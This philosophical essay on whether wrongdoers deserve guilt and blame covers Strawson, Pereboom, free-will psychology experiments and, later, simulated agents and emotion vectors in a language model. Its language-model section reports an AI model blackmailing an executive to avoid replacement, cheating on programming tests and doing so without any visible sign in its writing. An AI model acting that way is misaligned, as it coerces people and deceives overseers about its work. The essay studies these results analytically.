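In *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?*, Humbach (2019) applies similar reasoning to the law. Courts punish people on the assumption that their crimes came from their own minds. Humbach argues that if intentions are physical, they are "mere conduits for physical forces" that began outside the person long ago. He thinks that only a mind independent of physical law could deserve blame, and that no modern thinker should believe in such a mind.

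But a non-physical mind could still have causes. Suppose Ana has an immaterial soul whose selfish character, which she did not choose, made her prefer the match. Factors beyond her control would still have settled what she did. If nothing settled it, and the same soul in the same state could just as easily have sent her to Ben's house, her staying at home looks like bad luck. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, has argued that no mind, physical or not, could be the ultimate source of its choices. To be one, Ana would have to be responsible for the character that produced her choice, and so for an earlier choice that shaped it, and so on without end.

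Some philosophers believe in *agent causation*, in which a person causes a choice and nothing causes her to do so. Derk Pereboom, a leading critic of the idea that people deserve blame, thinks agent causation may be coherent but does not fit our best physical theories. Even if it exists, it is unclear why Ana would deserve to suffer more for a choice that nothing about her explains. P. F. Strawson raised a similar difficulty about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. He complained that people who think determinism would make it rational to give up resentment have never explained how the falsity of determinism would make it rational to keep resentment. Dualists therefore need to answer the argument as much as physicalists do.

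### Excusing an act and exempting a person

Strawson's own answer relies on his distinction between excuses, such as a lorry hitting Ana's car, and exemptions, such as being four years old. Ben would take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* to a four-year-old and think about how to manage or train her. He could be fond of her or sorry for her, but he could not seriously quarrel with her.

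Determinism would not give everyone an excuse, because it doesn't imply that people never know what they are doing or that someone always forces them to do it. It would not exempt everyone either, because it doesn't imply that all adults are deranged or childish. Strawson adds that children become responsible gradually. Their behaviour doesn't gradually stop having causes as they grow up, so causation can't be our reason for exempting the youngest ones.

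This is a convincing account of why people now excuse and exempt each other. But their reasons might commit them to a principle that they have not followed through. Pereboom tries to show this with a series of cases, which can be adapted to Ana:

- Neuroscientists secretly adjust Ana's brain that afternoon so that she reasons selfishly. She thinks the matter over, acts on her own desires and stays at home.
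- The neuroscientists programmed her at birth to reason this way.
- Her family and community trained her to reason this way when she was too young to resist.
- Ordinary physical causes led her to reason this way.

Many people would say Ana does not deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that she does not deserve blame in the last case either, because no difference between one case and the next is big enough to matter.

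*Compatibilists*, who think people can deserve blame even if determinism is true, have two replies. Some say that the neuroscientists make a difference because they are using Ana for their own purposes. Others start from the last case, where Ana seems to deserve blame, and work backwards. They say the manipulated Ana deserves blame too if she understands what she is doing and can respond to reasons. It is hard to believe she deserves blame if someone adjusted her brain an hour ago, but it is also hard to believe that nobody has ever deserved blame for anything. The series of cases shows that these two convictions conflict, but not which one we should give up.

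Strawson also thought it "practically inconceivable" that people could take the objective attitude to everyone all the time, because being open to resentment is part of having ordinary relationships. He said that if we could choose whether to take it, we should consider what human life would gain or lose, and whether determinism is true would be irrelevant to the choice. But this does not show that resentment is accurate. Ben's belief that Ana deserves his anger could be false even if life would be bleak without such beliefs.

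*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes another common reading of Strawson, on which nobody can challenge a whole practice using ideas that the practice itself creates. This reading gives him a better answer. Strawson says that we learn all that we mean by "desert" and "guilt" from how people resent, excuse and forgive. If so, anyone who says that desert requires an ultimate source must find that requirement in the practice. Ben asks whether Ana forgot, whether something stopped her and whether she cared, but never whether she created her own character. A critic could answer that Ben would add another question if he learned about the neuroscientists.

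### Sorrow and protest instead of resentment

Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in the *basic* sense, which means just because of what they did and not because blame would do some good. He thinks resentment includes the belief that its target deserves anger in this sense, so he concludes that this belief is always false and resentment is never fitting.

In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), Pereboom recommends moral protest in its place. Ben could tell Ana that she let him down and insist that she treat him better, without wanting her to suffer. He could also be sad about what she did. Ana could regret it, feel sorrow for Ben and decide to change. Pereboom accepts that painful remorse is a fitting response to having done wrong, but he denies that Ana deserves the pain.

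Compatibilists reply that Ana had all the control that desert requires. She knew that Ben was waiting, nobody forced her to stay, and she would have left at once if his sister had rung to say that he had collapsed. Compatibilists add that nobody *could* be an ultimate source. That does not refute Pereboom, who can agree and conclude that nobody ever deserves blame, because only an ultimate source could deserve it. To answer him, compatibilists have to explain what Ana deserves and why ordinary control over her actions is enough for her to deserve it.

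### Whether wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty

Many philosophers who reject harsh punishment find it more plausible that wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty. Dana Nelkin doubts that they do. She imagines people who never feel guilty but who wish they had not done wrong, resolve to do better and work hard at it. A world of such people seems better than ours because it contains less suffering.

Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, replies that this is the wrong comparison. He imagines two drivers who each kill a pedestrian when their brakes fail. Blane knew that his brakes needed repair but was too lazy to fix them. Inocencia's brakes had an undetectable flaw. Portmore asks us to compare a world where only Blane feels guilty with one where only Inocencia does, assuming the same consequences. It seems more just for Blane to suffer, even if it would be better still if nobody did.

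The comparison does not show that Blane deserves his guilt. Someone who thinks that nobody deserves to suffer can agree that it would be worse for Inocencia to feel guilty, because she would be mistaken about having done wrong.

Portmore has a better argument from the difference between fitting and deserved emotions. Fear of a dangerous animal is fitting, but you do the animal no injustice if you fail to fear it. By contrast, you can *owe* gratitude to someone who has been kind to you, and pretending to feel it isn't enough. Portmore thinks guilt is like gratitude in this way. On his view, Ana owes it to Ben to hold herself accountable, to show proper regard for him and to appreciate what she did, and she can do none of this without feeling guilty. Nelkin's imaginary people are a problem for this last claim, since someone who works hard to make up for a wrong seems to show regard for the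 victim whether or not they feel pain.

Clarke and Rawling argue in *Reason to Feel Guilty* that people deserve to feel guilty whenever guilt is fitting. Feeling grateful to someone who never helped you is gratuitous but not unjust. Blaming an innocent person is unjust, because she deserves *not* to be blamed. This is not true of someone who has done wrong. But if that were the only difference, Clarke and Rawling say, blaming her would be as gratuitous as thanking a stranger who did nothing for you. They conclude that she must positively deserve blame. Pereboom could answer that blaming her is not gratuitous because it accurately presents her as having done wrong, whereas thanking the stranger rests on a mistake.

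Clarke and Rawling also ask what Pereboom thinks desert would add, since he already accepts that painful remorse is fitting. They do not think deserved guilt has to involve payback, and they allow that Ana may have good reason not to feel guilty when she has other things to do. They and Pereboom nearly agree about how Ana should feel that evening, and disagree mainly about whether her pain is a matter of justice.

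This makes the demand for an ultimate source less compelling. Portmore quotes Galen Strawson's description of true moral responsibility as the kind that could make eternal torment in hell just. To deserve hell, a person would plausibly have to have created her own character. But if Ana deserves only an unpleasant evening of facing what she did to Ben, ordinary control over her actions may be enough. Portmore leaves open how much control deserved guilt requires.

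### What people do when they read about brains

Psychologists have tested whether people blame each other less when they learn that behaviour has physical causes. Azim Shariff describes a prediction by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen that brain research will slowly weaken belief in dualism, then people's intuitions about responsibility, and finally their support for punishment based on blame. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) reported four studies of this idea in *Free Will and Punishment*.

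| Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 244 American adults | Stronger and weaker belief in free will | Stronger believers gave more support to retribution, but not to punishment for its benefits. |
| 46 students | A passage by Francis Crick rejecting free will, and an unrelated passage | Crick's readers recommended about 5 years in prison, and the others about 10. |
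| 88 students | Articles about brain research, and articles about other science | Readers of the brain articles recommended shorter sentences and gave less blame (5.5 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale). |
| 68 students | The start and end of a neuroscience course and a geography course | Sentences fell significantly only among neuroscience students, but the two classes did not differ significantly in how much they changed. |

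In the three experiments on students, participants sentenced a fictional man who had beaten someone to death. In the two reading experiments, they learned that a treatment would almost certainly stop him from reoffending and that extra time in prison would not deter anyone else. A longer sentence would therefore mostly serve to make him suffer for what he did.

Even the students who read about brain research blamed the man heavily, so they did not see him as they would a four-year-old. Besides ordinary causation, the articles described experiments in which people's movements did not match their sense of consciously intending them. A reader might infer that the killer's conscious decisions had no effect on what he did, which would be a familiar kind of excuse. But a physicalist can say that Ana's decision was a brain event and also that it kept her at home.

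Other researchers have struggled to repeat such results. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, challenged people's belief in free will and found no effect on their moral behaviour, blame or decisions about punishment. Their judgements did depend on whether they thought the particular person had a choice. Strawson would expect roughly this, since Ben wants to know whether *Ana* could have come, not whether anyone ever has free will.

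In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching arguments against free will reduced belief in it by 0.29 of a standard deviation. This means that a randomly chosen person who had met these arguments would have a weaker belief in free will than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the arguments had no effect.

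Across nine experiments that measured punishment, people who had encountered the arguments punished less by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from 0.36 less to 0.07 more, so there may be no effect. The smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish the experiments that find an effect and leave the others unpublished. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated effect fell to zero, though they warn that such corrections are unreliable with so few experiments.

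These results leave open whether beliefs about free will affect blame. Most of the experiments used a short text or a list of statements, and the effect on people's beliefs seemed to fade within a single session. A person who became convinced over several years might change more. Other studies have repeatedly found that people who believe more strongly in free will also favour harsher punishment, but a third factor, such as a general belief that the world is just, could explain both.

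The arguments against free will also reduced belief in dualism by about as much as belief in free will. So even if they had clearly reduced blame, we would not know whether people blamed less because they thought that acts have causes or that there is no soul. Someone testing the argument about Ana would need to separate these beliefs. For example, one group could read that an immaterial soul makes every decision but that its God-given character determines what it will choose. If these readers also blamed wrongdoers less, that would suggest that believing choices are caused, rather than believing the mind is physical, reduces blame.

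Such an experiment could help show what people mean by desert. If people consistently stop blaming someone after learning that causes beyond that person's control settled the act, the ordinary idea of desert probably includes something like an ultimate source. If they go on blaming, the ordinary idea is probably more modest, and the argument against guilt relies on a requirement that most people don't accept. The weak effects found so far fit the second possibility slightly better. But people can apply their own ideas badly, as slave owners who believed in fairness did, so philosophers would still have to argue about whether anyone deserves to suffer.

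### Whether anyone has measured guilt

Shariff and colleagues asked people to judge a stranger's crime, not to report guilt about anything they had done themselves. Genschow and colleagues list dozens of published experiments on outcomes such as cheating, helping, gratitude and prejudice, but none on how guilty people feel. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), which started this line of research, found that people who read that genes and environment determine behaviour cheated more on an arithmetic task. But cheating is a poor measure of guilt, since these people may have expected to feel less guilty or may just have wanted an excuse. Genschow and colleagues also found no reliable effect on cheating across eight experiments.

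In *Guilty, free, and wise* (2010), Stillman and Baumeister found that people they had led to doubt free will learned less from emotional experiences such as guilt. This doesn't show that those people felt less guilty, since a person could feel just as guilty as before and learn less from it, perhaps because she no longer expected to be able to change.

The University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs* describes a more direct test. In it, 260 people write about a time they hurt someone and regretted it, then read arguments for determinism or for free will. The researchers then measure how far participants forgive themselves and how ashamed they feel. Researchers writing in Rationale Magazine (2026) say their own findings suggest that undermining belief in free will does not send people "into moral freefall". They also point out that shame often accompanies depression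 and that people who forgive themselves tend to have better wellbeing.

If Ana took part in the Melbourne experiment and forgave herself after reading about determinism, she might have decided either that she had never deserved to feel guilty or that she had deserved it but had now felt guilty for long enough. To find out which, the researchers would have to ask her whether her guilt on the evening of the match had been a mistake.

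## Evidence from simulated agents and language models

Running computer programs are purely physical, so if one could feel guilty, guilt would require nothing non-physical. Programs could also provide a test of the functional view, which holds that guilt is any state that plays a certain role in thought and behavior. If a program had a state that played this whole role and still felt no guilt, the view would be wrong. The programs studied so far have states that play only parts of the role, but researchers can measure and change those states much more precisely than they can in a brain.

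### Agents that pay for cheating

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, simulated populations of agents that repeatedly play the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two agents separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Each agent therefore gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 2 and its partner loses 1. An agent always does better in a single round by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

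Each agent has a guilt level that starts at zero and rises by one whenever it defects. When the level passes the agent's threshold, the agent penalizes itself by lowering its own payoff, which brings the level back down. In these simulations, the threshold is either so low that one defection triggers the penalty or so high that the agent never penalizes itself. After the penalty, some guilt-prone agents start cooperating, while others keep defecting and penalize themselves every time.

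The simulation includes two kinds of guilt. An agent with *non-social guilt* loses some of its payoff when it defects, whatever its partner is like. An agent with *social guilt* first checks on its partner, which also reduces its payoff. If the partner is defecting without guilt, the agent feels no guilt and keeps defecting.

Suppose that guilt lowers an agent's score by 2 points, checking lowers it by 0.1, and the game lasts ten rounds. All the guilt-prone agents in this table start cooperating once they have felt guilty.

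| Pair | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 10 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guiltless defectors | Both defect. | Both defect. | 0 and 0 |
| Two agents with non-social guilt | Both defect and pay 2. | Both cooperate. | 7 and 7 |
| Non-social guilt and a guiltless defector | Both defect, and the first pays 2. | Only the first cooperates. | −11 and 18 |
| Two agents with social guilt | Both defect and pay 2.1. | Both cooperate. | 6.9 and 6.9 |
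| Social guilt and a guiltless defector | Both defect, and the first pays 0.1. | The same happens every round. | −1 and 0 |

In a large population split evenly between two strategies, we can predict roughly which will spread by adding up what each scores against both. Non-social guilt scores 7 − 11 = −4 and guiltless defection scores 18 + 0 = 18, so the defectors take over. Social guilt scores 6.9 − 1 = 5.9 against the defectors' 0, so it can replace them. In general, social guilt has this advantage over guiltless defection if:

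γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

γ is the cost of guilt, γₛ is the cost of checking, Ω is the number of rounds, b is the benefit of receiving cooperation and c is the cost of giving it. In the example, the left side is 3.1 and the right side is 9.

Feeling guilty must also lose an agent more points than cooperating does, or social guilt can't compete with agents that feel guilty every time they defect but never reform. A partner with social guilt detects such an agent's guilt and starts cooperating, so the unreformed agent can exploit that partner for nine rounds and earn 18 points. If guilt takes away 0.5 points each time, the unreformed agent finishes with 18 − 5 = 13 points. If guilt takes away 2, it finishes with −2.

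In the full simulations, agents tended to copy others that scored better. When every agent could meet every other, social guilt spread only if agents lost few points by checking, and cooperation peaked when they lost about as many points from guilt as from cooperating. Non-social guilt could displace social guilt because it avoided the points lost to checking, but defectors then exploited it and it did not survive.

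Guilt-prone agents did better when agents met only their neighbours, because they formed clusters that partly protected them from defectors. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, social guilt dominated across a wide range of penalties for feeling guilty, and agents generally cooperated more. On networks where a few agents had many connections, even non-social guilt became common if the benefit of cooperation was large enough.

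These results show that a self-imposed penalty for cheating can spread, but it is doubtful that the penalty is guilt. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which presents another model of this kind, points out that such games contain only players, strategies and payoffs, and so cannot represent an emotional state. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulation, guilt is a number that the program subtracts from a score. A car park's computer could count how often a driver overstays and charge her after the first offence, but nobody would think that the computer felt guilty.

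A functionalist can agree, because human guilt has a much richer role. Nothing in the simulation represents the partner's loss or the thought that defecting is wrong. The agents also punish themselves instead of helping those they harmed. If Ana followed their rule, she could pay a fine, keep her next promise and never ring Ben.

Social guilt also differs from fitting guilt. If Ben had often let Ana down and never felt sorry, Ana, as an agent with social guilt, would feel nothing about leaving him at his door, though she might still have wronged him. The rule spreads because it stops agents from being exploited, whether or not it makes them feel guilty about the right things.

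### Emotion concepts in a language model

Unlike these simple agents, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about guilt and resentment. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words:

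1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The instructions told it to show a character feeling the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, so that only what was distinctive of each one remained. They call the result an *emotion vector*.
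4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

The vectors respond to more than individual words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was much more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model was working. In one scenario, the model played an email assistant that learned that a new system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding some of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. (The researchers used an early version of the model, because the final one too often recognised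 that the scenario was a test.)

Steering had similar effects on programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more likely to encourage a user who believed that his paintings predicted the future. The vectors therefore affect what the model does as well as the emotional tone of its writing.

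### What the study found about guilt and resentment

The 171 words include "guilty", "remorseful", "regretful", "resentful" and "indignant". The "guilty" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". It was also active when a user wrote that he felt terrible because he had forgotten his mother's birthday and she had found out he was at a party. The model can evidently recognise a situation that calls for guilt, but the guilt in this example was the user's.

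The main text describes no change in behaviour from steering guilt, remorse or resentment. The closest results concern anger. The "angry" vector was active when a user asked for ways to keep young people on low incomes playing a game that resembled gambling. The model identified the harm to these players and refused to help. This is more like indignation than resentment, since the harm would fall on other people and not on the model. In the blackmail scenario, strong steering towards anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. That looks like revenge, but angry people can also lash out without believing that anyone has wronged them.

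Researchers could test for guilt more directly by adapting the experiment with the fallen tower. In some runs, the model would carelessly damage a user's file, and in others the user would damage it. If the "guilty" vector became more active only when the model was at fault, and suppressing it reduced the model's effort to repair the file, the vector would be playing a substantial part of guilt's role.

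### Representing guilt and being in a state of guilt

Someone who reads a novel about a remorseful murderer represents remorse without feeling any. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same vectors for the user's emotions, a fictional character's and its own. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a pattern that stays active as long as a speaker has an emotion, but found no convincing one. The model can look back at earlier text, so it might recover the emotion when needed, but that differs from Ana's guilt, which bothers her all evening.

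The researchers conclude that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning that its representations of emotion concepts cause it to behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They do not claim that it feels anything. Anthropic's summary of the study compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison suits guilt well, because an actor playing Ana could weep and apologise without having let anyone down. But the model does real work as an assistant, so what it does in that role can harm real people.

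In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that even the term "functional emotions" claims too much. They say that the two main functions of emotions are to help people interpret situations and to reorganise how people respond. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt motivates people to make amends for what they did. Goldenberg and Gross accept that the model interprets situations to some extent, but they object that its vectors affect its output just as any other information would, without a lasting change in attention, speed or motivation.

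They also object that the model has one consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas activity in human brains varies from one instance of an emotion to the next. This objection is weaker, because a functionalist can allow that a machine might realise guilt more uniformly than people do. The point about lasting change is more serious, because much of guilt's role is to keep a person's attention on what she did until she has dealt with it. The change that steering produces lasts only because the researchers keep adding the vector.

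In *Functional Emotion Without Character* (September 2026), Zare agrees that the vectors affect behaviour but argues that the model lacks emotional *character*. Zare thinks character requires a body whose regulation gives the system something at stake, enough continuity for emotional episodes to form a history, and a model of itself that connects that history with lasting values. Guilt seems to need at least the last two, since Ana must recognise the broken promise as something *she* did.

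Zare also argues that emotion representations can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. That is right about the concept of guilt by itself, as it is about the word "guilty", but guilt is normally about a particular act. If a model represented itself as guilty of deleting a user's file that was still there, it would be mistaken, like the patient who confesses to an imaginary poisoning. Researchers therefore need to find out both whether the "guilty" vector is active and what the model represents the guilt as being about.

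The simulated agents record their defections and incur penalties for them, but have no concept of guilt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have the concept, but nobody has shown that it keeps such a record or incurs such penalties. An engineer could try to combine the two in one system, though some philosophers would still not call the result guilt unless it felt painful.

### Whether guilt has to hurt

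In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being could act morally and be morally responsible without having any experiences. On this view, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons, and understand why acts are right or wrong. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. For example, people hold many beliefs without feeling anything, and someone can understand that being a refugee is bad without having been one.

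Semler imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie harms someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason to deny that it is morally responsible.

Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's opponents, argues that moral agents must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, or they could not really care about the effects of their actions. Raffaele Rodogno thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept of wrongness without moral emotions, much as a blind person cannot fully grasp the concept of red. Semler replies that a blind person still has the concept of red and can learn how colours affect people, and that a being without feelings could similarly know that pain is bad and want others to avoid it. Semler admits that this is partly speculation, because no existing being has moral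 understanding without consciousness.

Even if Semler is right, the zombie may not feel guilty. It might be guilty, know it and make amends without feeling guilty, as Ana could if she admitted coolly that she had broken her word. If guilt is painful by definition, a being that cannot feel pain cannot feel guilt. It also could not suffer the guilt that Portmore thinks wrongdoers owe their victims. The loss of two points in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulation does not supply this pain, because losing points is painful only if someone minds losing them.

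Defenders of unfelt emotions, such as Díaz, can reply that guilt need not always hurt. But his examples involve people who can normally feel their emotions, so they give little support to the claim that a being that never feels anything could have guilt. Functionalists about pain have a better reply. If pain is itself a functional role, a being that played the whole role of guilt would hurt, and Semler's zombie would be impossible. The dispute about guilt then depends on the wider dispute about consciousness. Someone who thinks a perfect functional copy of Ana could lack feelings should conclude that guilt's functional role is not enough for guilt.

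A machine could be blameworthy even if it could not feel guilty. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can show a lack of good will, which makes it fitting to disapprove of them for what they do. Suppose a self-driving taxi abandoned Ben on the way to hospital because it found a more profitable fare. Ben could call it ruthless and protest. This kind of blame does not involve resentment, so he would not have to think the taxi could feel sorry.

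Semler suggests that there might be moral agents whose interests do not matter morally, because they are not conscious. A machine of this kind could wrong others, so its guilt, if it could have any, might be correct. But its resentment would always be mistaken, because nobody could wrong it.

### Companies that make amends

Companies do some of what guilty people do. Suppose a company discovers that it poisoned a river thirty years ago. Everyone involved has left, but the board admits fault, compensates the people who were harmed and changes the company's safety rules. Saying that the company *is* guilty sounds natural, but saying that it *feels* guilty sounds odd, unless we mean that some of its members do.

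Semler notes that many theories treat companies as moral agents without treating them as conscious. But companies consist of conscious people, so they don't show that something without any feelings could play the role of guilt. When a company pays for a past wrong, it may be because its directors feel ashamed of what their predecessors did.

Goldenberg and Gross argue that a group can have a genuine emotion of its own. When a group faces a threat, its members may focus on the danger and decide faster until the threat has passed. By the same reasoning, a company could have collective guilt if its wrongdoing changed what it paid attention to and how it acted until it had made amends. Someone who thinks guilt must hurt would call this a good policy rather than guilt.

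People harmed by companies often find compensation and a formal apology unsatisfying. This may be because they want someone to feel bad. It may also be because they suspect the company is only trying to avoid a lawsuit, and so isn't behaving as someone who felt guilty would. To separate these explanations, we would need a company that sincerely tried to put things right although nobody in it felt bad, and such a company would be hard to find.

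### Why people see guilty minds in robots

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute a "guilty mind" to robots. In law, this phrase refers to mental states such as knowledge and intention, not to feeling guilty. Each of 513 people read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether heavy rain diluted the fertiliser before anyone fell ill.

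People rated the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot, and much more wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution. They attributed knowledge to the robot much as they did to the man and the company. They could also choose a weaker description, that the robot "knew" in quotation marks, but did not prefer it. They blamed the company about as much as the man, and usually blamed the robot somewhat less.

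The experiment shows that people will readily describe a robot as knowing that it is doing harm. It is weak evidence that any robot knows this, because the story told participants what Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may first treat a robot as if it had beliefs and goals, which is a convenient way to predict what it will do, and then attribute real mental states to it. We might say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes, but we would not usually conclude that it has desires.

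People's blame also depended on more than the robot's mind. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people hold back from blaming a robot for serious harm because they don't want to excuse the humans responsible. If so, the amount of blame people assign to a robot is a misleading measure of what they think is in its mind.

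The experiment did not require anyone to judge whether the robot felt guilty. Even if most people had thought it did, they could have been wrong, as owners often are about their dogs. Such mistakes are easier to make with language models, which learn from many human apologies and can write a moving one whether or not they are in any state like guilt. Their writing may also show no trace of what affects their behaviour. In one run, after Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector, the model cheated on a programming test but wrote about its solution without any visible sign of desperation.
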